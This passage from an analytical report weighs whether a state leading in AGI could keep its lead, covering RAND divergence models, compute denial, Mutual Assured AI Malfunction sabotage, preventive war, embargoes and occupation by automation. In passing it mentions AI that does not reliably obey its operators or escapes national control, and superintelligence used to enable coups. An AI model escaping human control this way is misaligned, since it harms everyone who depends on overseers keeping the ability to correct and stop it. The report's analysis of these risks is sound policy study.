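This is a constant addition to the leader's growth, whereas in the model λx multiplies the existing gap, so the addition gets larger as the gap widens. Over five years, a constant addition of 0.5 a year would turn a twofold technology lead into a 24-fold lead, while a λx of 0.5 would turn it into a lead of more than 4,600-fold. The simulations may therefore overestimate how fast the most explosive leads grow. But even with a constant addition of 0.5, a leader starting from equality would reach a 100-fold technology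 lead in just over nine years, so an extreme gap would still be possible.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two ways the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to computing and hardware supplies to slow both its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

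| Follower's response | 100-fold gaps averted when λx is positive | When λx is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Without self-reinforcing technology, the growth of a lead depends on several links, including those between use and learning and between income and hardware. Denial weakens most of these links at once. When technology is self-reinforcing (λx is positive), the technology gap grows even if the follower disrupts everything else.

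But the difference partly reflects how strong Sytsma assumed these policies to be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a λx of 0.25 would fall to 0.19 and the lead would keep growing. Strong denial could make λx negative only if it started below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the positive range. A follower that could steal the leader's models repeatedly might lower λx much more. The high success rate in the other column is also imprecise, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

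When λx is positive, strong denial averts about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it starts while the income gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that a weaker early response generally works better than a strong late one. A real follower would have to recognise the danger before the income gap made it obvious, and it would need to control something the leader could not easily replace. China supplies some of the electrical equipment that American data centres depend on, but few other followers have anything comparable.

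### Human labour, changing conditions and politics

The main version of the model assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour. No task then requires a person, so the leader can expand its workforce as fast as it can supply hardware. Sytsma shows that a lead can still compound when AI is a good but imperfect substitute.

The result changes if people remain essential. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that extra AI labour is of limited use without more people. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the follower's AI already does as much work as its people, then by Sytsma's formula for effective labour, even unlimited AI labour would give the leader only twice as much effective labour per person as the follower. Better technology could still widen the income gap, but deploying more AI could not bring it close to 100-fold.

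The model also keeps the strength of each feedback constant for 20 years, but a software intelligence explosion would probably run out sooner. In the technology equation alone, a twofold lead with a λx of 0.3 grows to 22-fold after five years. If the self-improvement then runs out and λx falls to −0.14, the lead shrinks to about 1.5-fold by year 20, smaller than at the start. With constant values, the model can't produce this rise and fall. Sytsma notes that followers might also catch up faster when the gap is larger, which would turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap.

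A temporary 22-fold lead could still have permanent effects if the leader used it to secure resources, as in Davidson's argument about space. Sytsma's model does not include unclaimed resources, so a lead lasts only as long as the feedback that supports it.

The two approaches also treat trade differently. Davidson's leader sells AI services abroad, which may spread its technology, whereas Sytsma's RAND model represents such exchange only through the rates at which the gaps fade. The RAND model also leaves out alliances, third countries, sabotage, war and the possibility that AGI doesn't reliably do what its operators want. Any of these could change the feedback while the lead is growing.

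The income gap also does not measure power directly. The equations compare income per person, so if a rival had four times the leader's population, a 100-fold gap would be only a 25-fold gap in total output. Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the leader can coerce anyone.

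## Sabotage, coalitions and the political limits of a lead

In Sytsma's simulations, a follower can restrict the leader's supplies and markets, but it never attacks. A real follower that feared a permanent lead could also corrupt the leader's training runs, organise the leader's suppliers against it or bomb its data centres, all without matching the leader's AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

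Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable any project that seems likely to give one state a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state with vastly better AI could dominate the others if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it didn't, so other powers have a strong reason to sabotage its project. If every government knows this, none dares to make an all-out bid for superintelligence.

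The threats escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without people.

MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They consider AI projects easy targets because laboratories have lax security and data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. Protecting these projects would take time and money that the leader needs to stay ahead.

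Even imperfect sabotage could wear down a lead. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead but loses three months of progress to an attack every six months. The follower catches up after 18 months. But if the leader sabotages the follower equally often, both advance at half speed and the lead stays at nine months.

In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue to advance, but more slowly, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The essay reports no exercise in which sabotage or even missile strikes stopped AI development. The results of such exercises depend on what their designers assume about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work.

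### Seeing, reaching and striking a project

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this leaves a rival with no obvious moment to act. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months of 2026, with no clear point at which a rival should have intervened. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has even less information to go on.

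Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that a state would need a credible threat of sabotage to make its rival accept them, and would already need inspections to know when to carry out that threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. That is plausible for slower recursions, but in a fast case of Eth and Davidson's model, a rival would have only weeks to notice, decide and strike.

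Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks have limits too. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. By Greenblatt's formula, a leader that lost 11 per cent of its research compute would make software progress only about 5 per cent more slowly.

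These targets may also become harder to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually remove the need for huge data centres. If AI projects also became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would be much more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that MAIM requires security within a narrow range, with laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage them. It adds that most past sabotage has taken place in wartime.

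An attack on a laboratory could start the war that the threat of attack was meant to prevent. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia.

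Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist anyway, but a declared readiness to attack gives the other side a reason to hide its projects, which makes intelligence about them worse.

### How long rivals expect the lead to last

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. It examines four influences on the pressure to attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to the study's final version, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI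 to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting gain for whoever develops it first.

A simple inequality shows why durability matters. An attack looks worthwhile to the follower if:

chance of success × yearly harm from being behind × years the lead would last > cost of attacking

Suppose the follower expects 10 units of harm for each year it is behind. The other figures are also invented.

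| Type of attack | Chance of success | Cost, including retaliation | Attack looks worthwhile if the lead would last more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deniable cyberattack | 10% | 1 | 1 year |
| Missile strikes on exposed data centres | 50% | 30 | 6 years |
| Missile strikes on dispersed, hardened data centres | 10% | 30 | 30 years |

A lead of nine months would justify none of these attacks, while one of 20 years would justify the first two. The table also suggests why sabotage is much more likely than open war. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a low chance of success does little to deter an attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying.

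Predictions about how long an AGI lead would last are therefore partly self-defeating. Rivals who believe the lead would be permanent have more reason to cut it short, while rivals who expect it to erode can wait, which leaves the leader ahead until they catch up. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies develop AGI first, then steal the results and apply them better. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy.

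A leader confident of staying ahead has little reason to attack. If it expects rivals to catch up, however, it may be tempted to strike while it is stronger, even though the same expectation makes the follower less likely to attack. This may help to explain why Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States did not attack during its atomic monopoly, although American officials expected that monopoly to end.

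Neither government seems to hold the most dangerous beliefs now. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American peers to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A dramatic military success for AI could change these views, as Hiroshima removed doubts about the atomic bomb.

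### Why the case for racing undermines itself

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give a decisive military advantage and that rival governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous. Rivals could keep up by stealing the leader's work, and if they couldn't steal it, they would have a reason to attack before the leader gained that advantage.

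Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would probably show up in energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity. Finally, rivals might expect to win, but they would expect this only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

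Katzke and Futerman too quickly dismiss the case of a rival that has not yet understood the stakes. A government may race to get ahead of such a rival because it expects the rival will probably understand them later. Nuclear weapons may also deter an attack on the leader, although Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival could gamble on keeping the war limited. Their argument is still a serious problem for anyone who expects a decisive lead. It is much weaker against a state that wants only a modest advantage, and they accept that the United States could pursue one without racing to superintelligence.

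They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

The result depends on giving racing alone a low value because of the dangers of war, losing control of the AI and a seizure of power at home. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it held back too. At 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough, so a government that expected lasting dominance and dismissed the dangers would race regardless.

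In the RAND model presented in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China sabotage each other when they choose only once, even though cooperation would produce the most growth. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more chances to reward restraint.

### Resilience

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster whoever gets AGI first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Mazarr would add formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, better intelligence about its progress, and enough investment to avoid falling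 far behind. He argues that MAIM rests on a readiness to strike first, whereas Cold War peace rested on forces that could survive a first strike.

Resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed, as in the last row of the table, and makes being behind less frightening. A follower that can protect its power grid and nuclear forces for a few years can let the leader reach AGI first and catch up later. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, even suggests that states that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are more resilient.

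Mueller warns that a state pays for most of these defences in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Hendrycks and Khoja object that an opaque race between heavily hardened projects would invite panic. Their objection applies mainly to the most advanced AI projects, because a state can protect its hospitals and electricity supply without appearing to seek domination.

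### Embargoes and coalitions

An embargo is less violent than a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If the leader's compute would otherwise have doubled in a year, a complete embargo would leave it with half the compute it had planned to have by then. But its existing chips would keep running, so an embargo would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion. It would work better against a long industrial build-up.

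The countries best able to impose an embargo on the United States are mostly its allies. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan dominate key steps in making AI chips, but they rely heavily on American military support and would need a very good reason to join. Recursive self-improvement might give them one, because an AI that escaped American control would threaten allies as well as enemies.

An embargo is easiest to maintain when one country controls the supply. If five countries could each meet the leader's needs, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing to sell, all five would refuse only 33 per cent of the time. The leader could also offer early access to its AI to the first country that agreed to sell.

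Weaker states could instead combine their chips and researchers, or share a stolen model. But whichever country hosts the shared data centres could become the next leader. The other members might demand copies of every model to preserve the balance of power, which would make the models somewhat less secure.

### Bargaining for access

A state that can disrupt the leader's project can offer to leave it alone in exchange for a share of the benefits. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the leader, and sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of ruining the project. The project's expected value is then 60, so the leader would gain from any deal that ended the sabotage and gave away less than 40. MIRI suggests combining threats with assurances that the leader will share the benefits.

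Such a deal is hard to enforce because the follower may lose its bargaining power once the leader has AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the power shift problem. A promise made today has to remain credible when breaking it would bring enormous gains and few penalties. The government that made it may also lose office or change its mind.

The leader could give its rivals something in advance, such as chips or model weights, but this would immediately reduce its lead. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten its rivals' survival later. They think it would be very hard to reassure rivals completely if a decisive lead were certain. But rivals will probably be unsure whether such a lead is possible and whether the leader would abuse it, so partial reassurance could be enough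 to prevent an attack. Rivals who expect to catch up only need to trust the leader until they do.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, special hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government business and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. Such a cartel could work well for drones but is less promising for AGI, because the same general model could design both medicines and missiles.

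### Companies, voters and the will to use a lead

In the United States, private companies develop the best AI, and the government may not be able to use it as it likes. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control AGI from a private laboratory. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that companies try to set limits, though it reportedly did not stop American forces from using Claude in Iran.

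A company's independence might not reassure rivals anyway. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that plays the board game Go better than any human. The military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Corporate limits could therefore make a lead less useful to the US government while the Chinese government remained just as alarmed by it.

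Voters may not restrain the leader much either. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. But governments have sometimes accepted limits on their own power for the sake of stability. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

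### Military superiority and political control

A technological leader that wins a war still has to turn victory into the political result it wants. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. Fearon argues that neither new weapons nor a more productive economy gives a state control over foreign territory or governments.

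AGI could even make occupation harder. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. If people under occupation suspected that the occupier's arguments came from an AGI, they might distrust even honest ones, and nationalist resistance could harden. He also doubts that a nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

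How much this limits a leader depends on its aims. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's chemical arsenal while Saddam Hussein remained in power. A leader that only wanted to keep a defeated rival from building AGI could similarly monitor the rival's chip factories and data centres without governing it. But Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and AI would become harder to monitor as training needed fewer chips.

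### Automated soldiers and officials

Military occupations have depended on people, and AGI might replace many of the people needed. Families would not grieve for destroyed robots, and robots would not refuse orders unless someone had designed them to. AI could also monitor a population's messages and run its public services. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain totalitarian rule.

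Automation would make small countries much easier to occupy than a rival great power. A military rule of thumb calls for about 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 inhabitants to keep order in a hostile country. For China's 1.4 billion people, that would be 28 million. At three million humanoid robots a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's more cautious range for 2030, building 28 million robots would take more than nine years. A country of 25 million people would need 500,000, or two months' production. Drones and cameras could replace some patrols, but the larger country would still need far more robots.

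Surveillance can identify people who resist, but it does not make them cooperate. An occupier that still needed local engineers, doctors and officials would have to win some of them over. The more of their work AI could do, the less consent the occupier would need, and the less relevant the lesson of Afghanistan and Iraq would be.

The same automation would remove restraints inside the leading country. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup far more likely to succeed. Rivals would trust American promises less, because soldiers and officials could no longer obstruct a leader who broke them. This would give rivals another reason to act before the automation was complete.
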